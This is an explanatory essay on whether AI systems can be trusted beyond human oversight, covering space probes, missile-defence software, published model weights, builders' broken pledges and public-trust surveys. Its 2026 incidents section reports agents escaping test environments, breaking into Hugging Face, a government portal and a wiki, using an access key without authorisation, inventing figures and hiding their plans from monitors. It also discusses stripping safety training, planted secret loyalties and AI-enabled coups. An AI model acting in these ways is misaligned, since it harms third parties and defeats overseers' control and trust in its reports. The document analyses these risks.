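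The proposal illustrates the scales with a spacecraft that uses a neural network to dock with another. At level 7 of the readiness scale, the real spacecraft practises in orbit with a simulated partner, so the two cannot collide. At level 8, two real spacecraft approach each other in stages, and the software requests permission before each one. The proposal also describes tests in which two spacecraft 50 kilometres apart behave as if they were one kilometre apart. This works for software that accepts the positions it receives, but an AGI that checked them against its own cameras might realise it was being tested.

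Even at level 9, operators watch for anomalies and a separate safety program may intervene. The scales thus describe how to earn more independence under supervision, and supervision remains necessary at every level. The first probe to another star could not reach level 9 anyway, because that requires success in several earlier missions. The scales also leave out the public, so a system could have every operator's trust without anyone else having a say.

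Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, describe four kinds of interstellar probe that would need increasingly broad abilities.

| Probe | What its AI would have to do |
|---|---|
| Explorer | Carry out a science programme that people defined before launch, and handle faults on the way |
| Philosopher | Devise its own research, test its own hypotheses, and perhaps build copies of itself |
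| Founder | Build a habitat from local materials, and perhaps raise the first human children there without adults |
| Ambassador | Communicate with an alien intelligence without harming it or endangering humanity |

An Explorer resembles a rover with a longer communication delay. Hein and Baxter expect it to perform poorly in surroundings very different from those in its training data. A Philosopher could overcome this by rewriting its own software, possibly including its goals, but they leave open how to ensure that it takes no harmful actions.

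An Ambassador probe would need rules about when to reveal itself and whether to disclose Earth's location. Hein and Baxter suggest that people debate these rules publicly and agree on them before launch. They also argue from a theorem in logic that the probe could not prove that a more capable alien AI is safe. However, as with Rice's theorem, a general limit does not rule out a proof about one particular program.

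Hein and Baxter say testing before launch is mandatory, and propose simulations followed by work such as asteroid mining and building bases on the Moon or Mars. They prefer the outer solar system for the most realistic trials, because the signal delay there makes human intervention difficult. A trial near Neptune would still allow a reply within about eight hours, so engineers could learn from a failure like Remote Agent's. But their design switches the AI off between the stars because there is too little power to run it. The AI would restart after decades or centuries of exposure to radiation, where nobody could check whether it still worked as it had in the trials.

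They also doubt that most of these missions need AGI, because narrow systems could in principle do many of the individual tasks. A civilisation might therefore reduce the need for trust by sending an Explorer first and using what it reports to decide whether a more capable machine is worth the risk. This would add a long delay, since even the nearest star would take decades to reach at a tenth of the speed of light.

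### Software for a war that nobody could rehearse

Speed can put a system beyond human oversight as completely as distance can. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system of sensors and weapons, many of them in space, that would destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. Computers would have to direct the battle, which would last perhaps half an hour to an hour and a half. In 1985 the organisation in charge appointed a panel on the computing this would require. The software engineer David Parnas, a member of the panel, resigned that June.

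Parnas had advised the US Navy for years and did not object to military work in general. He explained in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), that he did not believe anyone could build the software and justifiably trust it. Programmers would have to write code to recognise warheads and decoys whose characteristics the enemy could keep secret until the attack. The system would have to work the first time it was used, with computers that depended on one another and on sensors that might be destroyed during the battle.

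Large programs normally become reliable because people use them, find faults and repair them, often for years. Parnas pointed out that the only realistic test of a missile shield would be a nuclear war, which would be too short for anyone to repair the software. Simulations could include only the attacks their designers had imagined. Testers also could not safely assume that software that worked in two similar situations would work in a third between them. Engineers can often assume this about a bridge, but changing a single bit can completely alter what a program does. Parnas did not expect formal verification to solve the problem either, because nobody could write a complete specification of the battle.

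He concluded that the shield would not achieve its purpose even if its software happened to be correct. Reagan wanted to make nuclear missiles obsolete, but American leaders would not give up their own missiles for a defence they could not trust. Soviet leaders could not be sure that the shield would fail, so they would have a reason to build more missiles.

The rest of the panel, which became known as the Eastport Study Group, disagreed. It reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible if the designers chose a simple structure from the start. It criticised earlier plans for tight central control and recommended groups of weapons that could fight with little coordination. Engineers could then test one group to estimate how the whole system would perform. Other defenders replied that the shield did not have to be perfect, since stopping most of the missiles would make an attack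 less attractive. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories cited the telephone network as proof that engineers could build a huge, dispersed and reliable computer system.

Looser coordination makes testing easier and answers much of the worry about size. It gives less protection against an unforeseen kind of decoy, because groups that run the same software would all make the same mistake. Parnas also said that he was asking for trustworthiness, not perfection. Nobody could justifiably claim that the shield would stop 90% of the missiles if a single fault might let all of them through. Engineers had improved the telephone network over decades of daily use, and no enemy was trying to disrupt it in unexpected ways. Even so, a fault in a software update disrupted AT&T's long-distance service for about nine hours in January 1990, because the switches shared the fault and kept triggering it in one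 another.

The United States never built the full shield, so nobody knows who was right about it, but a smaller system provides some evidence. In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the battery's clock. A rounding error grew the longer the computer ran, reaching a third of a second after about 100 hours, so the system looked for the missile in the wrong part of the sky. The Army had learned of the problem from Israeli data two weeks earlier and had already written a correction, which arrived in Dhahran the day after the attack.

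The Patriot case supports Parnas's view that use is important, because the fault came to light only when crews ran the system for much longer than its designers had expected. It also shows how repairs between battles can improve a weapon, since the corrected software could protect other batteries. A shield against an all-out nuclear attack could not be improved this way, because it would have only one battle.

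### Published weights

When a company keeps a model's weights (its trained parameters) on its own computers, every request passes through them, so the company can refuse requests, look for misuse, suspend a customer or replace the model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users excessively.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer change or withdraw the copies that run elsewhere. It can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it, and people who want the flaw will keep the old version. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but a court can enforce it only against someone it can identify and reach. Deleting the original file has no effect on the copies.

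The builder also does not control how others alter a published model. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported removing most of the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests with one graphics processor and a budget of less than $200. Evidence that the published model behaves well therefore may not apply to the altered versions that people run.

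A model can also become public without its developer deciding to publish it. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put them on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove the files but could not recover the copies.

Open models are now fairly close to the leading closed ones. Xiaomi claims that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 46.3 on an index that combines several benchmarks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026). Artificial Analysis, which publishes the index, gave the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, a score of 58 that month. A single index is a rough guide, but a serious flaw in one of today's open models would affect a much more capable system than LLaMA.

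Unlike a distant probe, a copied model can be switched off wherever somebody finds it, because each copy needs a computer, electricity and usually a person who chose to run it. People can also adapt, for example by repairing the software that a model has learned to attack.

The first argument for publishing a model's weights is that outsiders can repeat the builder's tests and know that they are testing the system people actually use. AuditBench could plant hidden behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B and examine its internal activity because Meta had published the weights. Such scrutiny provides real assurance, although inspecting the weights cannot rule out every backdoor. But if it begins only on the day of publication, an auditor who finds a dangerous flaw can warn people but cannot get the model withdrawn.

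A second argument for publishing a model's weights is that it spreads power. If only a few companies have the strongest systems, everyone else depends on those companies' intentions, and they can raise prices, cut off a customer or quietly change how a model answers. A builder can't change weights that someone has already downloaded, so the permanence that prevents correction also protects users. But the largest models need expensive computers, so publication shares power mainly among those who can afford to run them.

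*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, accepts that builders cannot withdraw published weights and can barely monitor their use. It argues that danger should be measured by marginal risk, the harm that publication adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Critics of publication can accept this measure and still reach a different conclusion about a more capable model. A model that adds little risk today may also add more once someone combines it with better tools, and the builder cannot withdraw it then.

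Builders can remove some dangers from a model before they publish it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt. The method also depends on knowing which subject to leave out, which is much easier for biological weapons than for a tendency to deceive.

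A company can also offer a model through its own computers for some months before it publishes the weights. Outsiders have less access during that time, but the company can still withdraw the model if users discover a serious fault. The trial will miss faults that appear only after people alter the weights, so to find those the company would have to let testers retrain the model too.

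## The builders' own record

A company that tests a model internally before release also judges the results, and often nobody outside the company has seen all of them. People who must rely on the released system therefore have to judge its builders as well as the system itself.

### Who gains and who bears the loss

Builders know more about their systems than anyone else, and they profit from a release but share its harms with everybody. Suppose a release would earn its builder a profit *G* and benefit other people by *B*, but would cause a loss *L* with probability *q*. People as a whole gain on average if *G* + *B* is greater than *qL*. A builder who bears only a fraction *s* of the loss gains on average if *G* is greater than *qsL*.

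If a system earns its builder $5 billion, creates $10 billion in other benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, the expected loss is $100 billion, nearly seven times the total benefit. If the builder bears only 1% of that loss, its expected share is $1 billion, so it still expects to make money by going ahead.

Courts can increase the builder's share by making it pay damages, but they can't take more than the company is worth. Anthropic's value settled at around $1.3 trillion after it went public in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A 1% chance of losing it all has an expected cost of $13 billion, enough to deter the release in the example. But the deterrent would still be only $13 billion if the possible harm were a hundred times larger. For a probe that might do harm in 10,000 years,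 the deterrent would be close to zero.

Builders also care about things other than money, and they and their families live in the same world as everyone else. But competition can push even a cautious builder to hurry. In June 2026 Anthropic explained why it would not pause alone. It said that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" (Quartz, 2026), because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead, and that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos. The argument gives Anthropic a convenient reason to continue, but by making it Anthropic also admits that outsiders should not take builders' word about a pause.

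### Secret loyalties and coups

A dishonest builder could give a system a secret loyalty to one person or group. *AI-enabled coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, includes this risk in a wider argument. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, also discussed it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

So far, anyone who seizes power has needed many other people to cooperate, and those people may refuse. In August 1991 Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters would not need to persuade people to cooperate.

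If a plot needs *n* people, and each independently refuses or reports it with probability *r*, the chance that everyone goes along is (1 − *r*)^*n*. With *r* at 5%, the chance is about 0.6% for a plot that needs 100 people and 77% for one that needs five. Plotters choose accomplices they trust, so the real chances are higher, but a plot that needs fewer people is still safer for them.

Davidson and his co-authors described several ways AI could help such a group. A head of state or a company's leader might openly insist on systems that obey them personally. A few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves. Or someone might plant a secret loyalty in a system and wait to use it until armed forces and government offices had adopted the system. Each institution that adopted the system in good faith would add to the plotter's power. The loyalty could also spread to later systems,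 because AI is doing more of the work of training its successors.

Hidden favouritism has appeared in one small and clumsy case. In February 2025, users of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. Users caught it because the instructions were in plain text, which the chatbot would repeat. A loyalty trained into a model's weights would leave no such text. xAI could reverse the change at once because Grok ran on the company's own computers.

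Better control over machines makes this danger worse, because a perfectly obedient system would also obey a plotter, whereas the soldiers in Moscow refused to.

Critics can reply that plotters would have to trust the machine too. A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI, one with its own aims, to take power. The plotter would be relying on AI to seize power and could not easily use people to keep it under control. This risk might deter a sensible plotter, but if it does not, the public faces the danger of an AI takeover as well as a coup. The same discussion included the suggestion that a successful coup would at least be evidence that alignment works, since the AI would have handed power to the person who gave the orders. It would be evidence, but only that the AI was obedient.

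Builders could train systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, as Davidson and his co-authors recommend. This would protect against a customer or official who misused the system, but less so against the builder, because whoever trains the refusal can also train an exception to it. A system that judges for itself which orders are legitimate might also refuse a legitimate correction.

Rival builders also offer some protection, since their systems could help expose or resist a disloyal one, but only while no builder is far ahead of the others. A large company might also struggle to keep a planted loyalty secret, although only a few employees would need to know about it. No builder is known to have planted a serious secret loyalty in a system it sold. The concern that one might rests on motive and opportunity, and on laboratory experiments in which auditors missed many of the loyalties and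 other behaviours that researchers had planted.

### Promises and practice

In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On the commitment to protect model weights from theft, 11 companies scored 0%, including Apple, Meta and Nvidia. Theft matters here because stolen weights, like published ones, cannot be recalled.

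A company that scored 0% may have protected its weights well and said nothing about it, but outsiders cannot tell, so they have no assurance. The study also found that the commitments were often vaguely worded and that some commitments were unsuitable for companies that do different kinds of work. It found fault with the design of the scheme as well as the companies, because nobody had created a way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

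AI companies have also been accused of breaking more specific promises. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team responsible never received anything close to that. In August 2025 TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking a pledge made at a summit in Seoul, because it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

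Anthropic made the most important reversal in February 2026, when it removed a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The pledge had required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, and to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

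Anthropic argued that if careful builders stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* reports that, in the same week, the US defense secretary gave Anthropic a deadline to open its technology to unrestricted military use. The timing does not show that one event caused the other.

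The company's reasoning may be sound. Keeping the pledge could make everyone less safe if a pause by one builder only hands the lead to a less careful one. But a pledge is meant to hold when the company later wants to be free of it, and the temptation to compete was foreseeable when Anthropic made this one. The public can learn little about what a company will do under pressure from a promise that the company withdraws when it becomes hard to keep.

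Anthropic can point to goals it has met under the new policy. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says it completed one in October, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, and to match the combined results of the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set the goal, the deadline and the test, and judged the result.

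### The incidents of 2026

During 2026, several builders' AI agents entered outside systems without permission. The best-documented case began in OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models escaped their isolated environment, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible for the incident.

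The table compares how quickly builders learned of such incidents and told anyone about them. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report and its later public statement. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* gives the dates for the Australian portal and the September incident, and Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* covers the German wiki. The Anthropic entry comes from a July 2026 Anadolu Agency report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

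| Builder and outside system | When it happened | When the builder learned of it | When others were told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Public: 30 July |
| OpenAI: DseWiki, a German coding forum | From mid-May | Weeks before the press reported it | Outside researchers and Reuters told the public first |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | Australian government: 10 September |
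| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Public: 21 July |
| OpenAI: a public chatbot service | 20 September | About 15 minutes later | Public: by 25 September |

OpenAI told the public about the attack on Hugging Face a day after connecting its own agents to it. But Hugging Face had detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI made the connection. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May OpenAI's models had reached the open internet from their tests and an internal team had noticed. Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several such warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

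The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says instead that the agents went on for two months without anyone realising what they were doing. Both accounts may be right, because a team can notice that models have reached the internet but not work out what they are doing there. When builders say they did not know about a fault, they may mean that the people with the authority to act did not know.

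In the Australian case, an agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into the portal and opened both public and private files. The authorities said it reached no personal data. OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 30 to inform the government. The first delay is mostly a matter of ability, in Mayer and colleagues' sense of the word, because the company's monitoring missed the intrusion. The second is harder to excuse because OpenAI knew by then what had happened, though it may have needed some of that time to investigate.

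OpenAI chose not to publicise the German wiki incident, in which its agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. It said it had considered the behaviour similar to examples it had already published, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The industry did lack a standard, but the people whose forum the agents altered were affected whether or not the incident was new to researchers.

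In September OpenAI introduced a process for reporting such incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The company promised to publish incidents sooner, even before it had fully corrected the behaviour. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists the first six, some of which OpenAI had discovered on 25 May, almost four months earlier. In one, a model used an access key without authorisation while looking for figures on earnings in a California county. It did not find the figures, so it made some up and presented them as genuine.

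A month later, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them "critical" and had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI also found that its agents had behaved improperly on the websites of US agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* reports that in at least 53 cases, an agent had moved an image from a ChatGPT user's activity elsewhere. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but the company admitted that moving the images was not a proper use of it.

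OpenAI lets each affected organisation decide whether to make its own case public. This gives organisations time to repair weaknesses, but it also means nobody outside OpenAI can compile a full list of cases.

OpenAI's record may look worse than its rivals' partly because it has searched harder and published more. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic and Meta have reported smaller incidents. It also quotes US congressman Suhas Subramanyam, who could not be sure that the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented, because reporting is still voluntary. A builder that never examined its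 logs would have nothing to disclose, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety unless outsiders know how hard the builder looked.

### Pauses and delays

The builders also took steps that delayed their work and cost them money. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and moved resources into safety work. It paused training again after the September incident, the second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

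The second pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted research environments. The agents found several, and OpenAI fixed the faults and tightened its network restrictions before resuming training on 1 October. It also decided not to resume training the model involved in the September incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) shows that OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks the public could not tell whether the pause was still in force.

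Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Withholding a model that is almost ready for sale is probably a greater sacrifice than an 11-day pause, and OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public was exposed.

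On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it had also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained AI for research on future models. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that dozens of engineers had already moved to safety and related work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

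Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic paused anyway. It did not accept the case for a general pause, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but only the company can say when that condition is met. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, had doubted in June that the company's earlier call for an option to slow down was genuine, and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

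A pause is stronger evidence that a builder is careful if a careless builder would have been less likely to pause. Suppose people think a builder is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that after a public scandal, a careful builder would pause 80% of the time and a careless one 40%. A pause then raises the probability that the builder is careful from 50% to 67%. If there were no scandal, and a careful builder would still pause 80% of the time but a careless one only 10%, a pause would raise it to 89%.

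OpenAI paused after incidents that had already drawn public attention. Amodei says no incident caused Anthropic's delay, which makes the delay better evidence in this respect than OpenAI's pause, though the whole industry was under pressure by then. Anthropic may also have lost less than it seemed to. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news and that it had been facing growing criticism from the AI safety community. If investors reward a short delay, even a careless company has a reason to announce one.

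OpenAI argued in June that companies should not settle these questions alone. In a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it said that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. By November, Amodei also wanted binding law because he had concluded that voluntary measures would not get every company to comply.

Employees can also provide evidence, because they see more than outsiders do. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and said people in the industry had good reason to think AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Financial Express reports that several other former AI employees then spoke about their own resignations. Someone who gives up a well-paid job to issue a warning is probably sincere, but the forecast could still be wrong.

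### Investigators from outside

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited three researchers from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research into its offices. They published a 91-page analysis in August. The Indian Express calls METR's account the most comprehensive so far and says it revealed alarming new details, including the agents' attempts to keep their plans secret. OpenAI would have had little reason to let the researchers in if it wanted only to protect its reputation.

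OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the researchers could examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the trouble had begun in May. They had only a few days in the offices. They also used AI models similar to those under investigation to help with the analysis, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found these models "very credulous" about the agents' explanations of their own behaviour. The investigation is therefore good evidence about one week, but much weaker evidence about why the earlier warnings led to nothing, which matters more for judging OpenAI.

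In October METR and Redwood reported that, in a separate pilot review earlier in the year, they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs. METR has since called for outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Later in 2026 some builders began to admit outside evaluators for longer periods.

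### Remedies that depended on access

In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after about 15 minutes, and a person began to examine it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. Almost none of that time was signal delay. Builders can shorten the time between review and shutdown, and OpenAI has revised its procedures, but the episode suggests that an off switch may work slowly on Earth too.

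OpenAI could still stop the run. Everything else the builders did in 2026 to limit the damage also depended on their access to the systems or to the records those systems had left. OpenAI was able to repair its test environments and retire a model because both were on its own computers. Anthropic could postpone training because it had not begun. A builder that has released a probe or published a model's weights can still pause its work, but the pause would affect only its later systems.

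Notifying the victims also depended on access. OpenAI discovered the Australian intrusion in August by reviewing records of what its models had done in June. When someone else runs a copy of a published model, that person holds the records, and the builder may never see them. A probe would carry its records with it, and its own software would choose what to send home.

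## What the public and experts say about trust

Most people who would have to rely on a released AI cannot examine the system or its builders' records. Surveys measure how much they trust both anyway. But "trust in AI" can mean willingness to use it, belief that it is safe, or confidence in the companies that build it, and people's answers on the three differ widely.

### Using AI without trusting it

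Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report a survey of 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. The full results, in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), include these answers:

| Subject | What people were asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Whether they ever use an AI chatbot | 49% do |
| Effects | AI's impact on society over the next 20 years | 16% positive, 31% equally positive and negative, 40% negative |
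| Companies | Their confidence in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" | 8% a great deal or quite a bit, 25% some, 59% not too much or none |
| Government | Their confidence in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively" | 5% a great deal or quite a bit, 20% some, 67% not too much or none |

In August 2024, 33% of adults said they had ever used a chatbot, when asked a slightly different question. Use therefore rose by about half in 18 months, while the share with little or no confidence in the companies stayed at 59%.

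YouGov (2026) found in the same month that 63% of Americans had used AI and that 58% trusted it not much or not at all, so at least 21% had used it despite having little or no trust in it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) shows that 34% of heavy users expected AI's impact to be negative and 23% expected it to be positive. Among non-users, the figures were 46% and 11%. This difference does not show that using AI reassures people, because those who like it may use it more.

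People can use a tool they distrust because they can check its work or ignore it. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April. On average, 63% agreed with the statement "I don't always trust AI tools, but I use them anyway". Only 31% agreed with "I trust AI tools, so I don't check their work", the statement closest to reliance without oversight, and even they could start checking again at any time.

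Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for a study published in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 58% of employees used AI at work at least semi-regularly and 53% trusted it for work. The researchers asked whether people rely on AI's output when making decisions and whether they are comfortable giving it the information it needs. These questions measure willingness to depend on AI, which is trust in the strict sense, but not belief that AI is safe, since an employee may rely on a tool because her employer expects her to.

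### Confidence in the builders

Gallup (2025) surveyed 3,007 US adults from 5 to 12 May 2025 and found that 31% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. The figure fell to 27% in the next survey (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Among adults under 30 it fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. The question covers any business that uses AI, including banks and shops, not just the companies that build it.

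Most of this trust is also weak. In 2025, 31% of respondents trusted businesses, but only 3% trusted them a lot. In the February 2026 survey, 33% of Americans had at least "some" confidence in AI companies, but only 8% had more than that.

In a poll published on 30 September, after the summer's incidents, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. In February, 59% lacked confidence in the companies themselves, but the questions differed, so the comparison cannot show how much the incidents damaged trust.

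People sometimes judge machines and humans differently. In the 32-country survey by Ipsos, 55% trusted AI not to discriminate against any group, but only 47% trusted people not to. Also, 47% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. The computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting on the September poll in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humans.

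Some surveys measure a company's general reputation. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) describes asking people whether they trust each AI brand "to do the right thing". Someone might say yes because a company's search engine has always worked well, but that is weak evidence about what the company would do with an AGI.

Trust in a builder may also depend on its nationality. Campaign Asia's *Foreign companies lose trust edge as APAC turns inward, Edelman finds* (2026) reports that people trusted companies based in their own country more than foreign ones, by 29 percentage points in Japan, 28 in both Singapore and South Korea, and 14 in Thailand. These figures cover companies of all kinds, but most leading AI builders are American or Chinese, so most of the world would be relying on a foreign company if one of them released a system beyond oversight.

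### Confidence in governments

The share of Americans with little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI rose only from 62% in August 2024 to 67% in February 2026. Gottfried and colleagues found much larger changes within each party:

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
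| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

A Democrat was president during the first survey and a Republican during the second, so many people seem to have been judging whoever was in office. That is a reasonable way to judge a regulator this year, but it is little help in judging institutions that would have to deal with a released system for generations.

Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In an Ipsos survey reported by Stanford HAI, conducted from 21 March to 4 April 2025 with 23,216 adults in 30 countries, an average of 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. National figures ranged from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), based on surveys in 25 countries that same spring, found that 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI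 effectively. On the February 2026 question, only 25% had at least some confidence. Opinion may have changed during the year, but the first two US results come from roughly the same time and still differ by 13 points.

The 25-country survey also found that a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Most of the leading builders are based in those two countries.

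Trust in AI tends to be higher in emerging economies. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia regularly used AI at work, and trust was similarly high. In most of Europe and North America, about half used it and 40% to 48% trusted it. Part of this gap may come from the sample, because online surveys in emerging economies overrepresent young, urban and educated people. However, the differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education.

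Part of it may also reflect trust in institutions generally. Edelman's *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026) covers 33,938 people in 28 countries, surveyed between 25 October and 16 November 2025. They rated how much they trusted business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations "to do what is right". Trust averaged 66% in developing countries and 49% in developed ones.

People in some countries may also be more likely to agree with whatever statement a survey offers. In China, 79% told Ipsos that they didn't always trust AI tools but used them anyway, and 52% said they trusted the tools and so didn't check their work. At least 31% must have agreed with both statements, which are hard to reconcile, and in India the minimum overlap was 30%. High reported trust in AI may therefore partly reflect this tendency to agree.

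### How experts differ from the public

In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. Stanford HAI reports that 73% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. For medical care the figures were 84% and 44%. Only 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected a positive effect on elections.

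The experts were US-based authors or presenters at AI conferences who said their work related to AI. They knew more about AI than the public, but many had careers that depended on it, and probably few were safety specialists. Experts could also expect benefits from AI without trusting its builders. More than half had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, much like the public.

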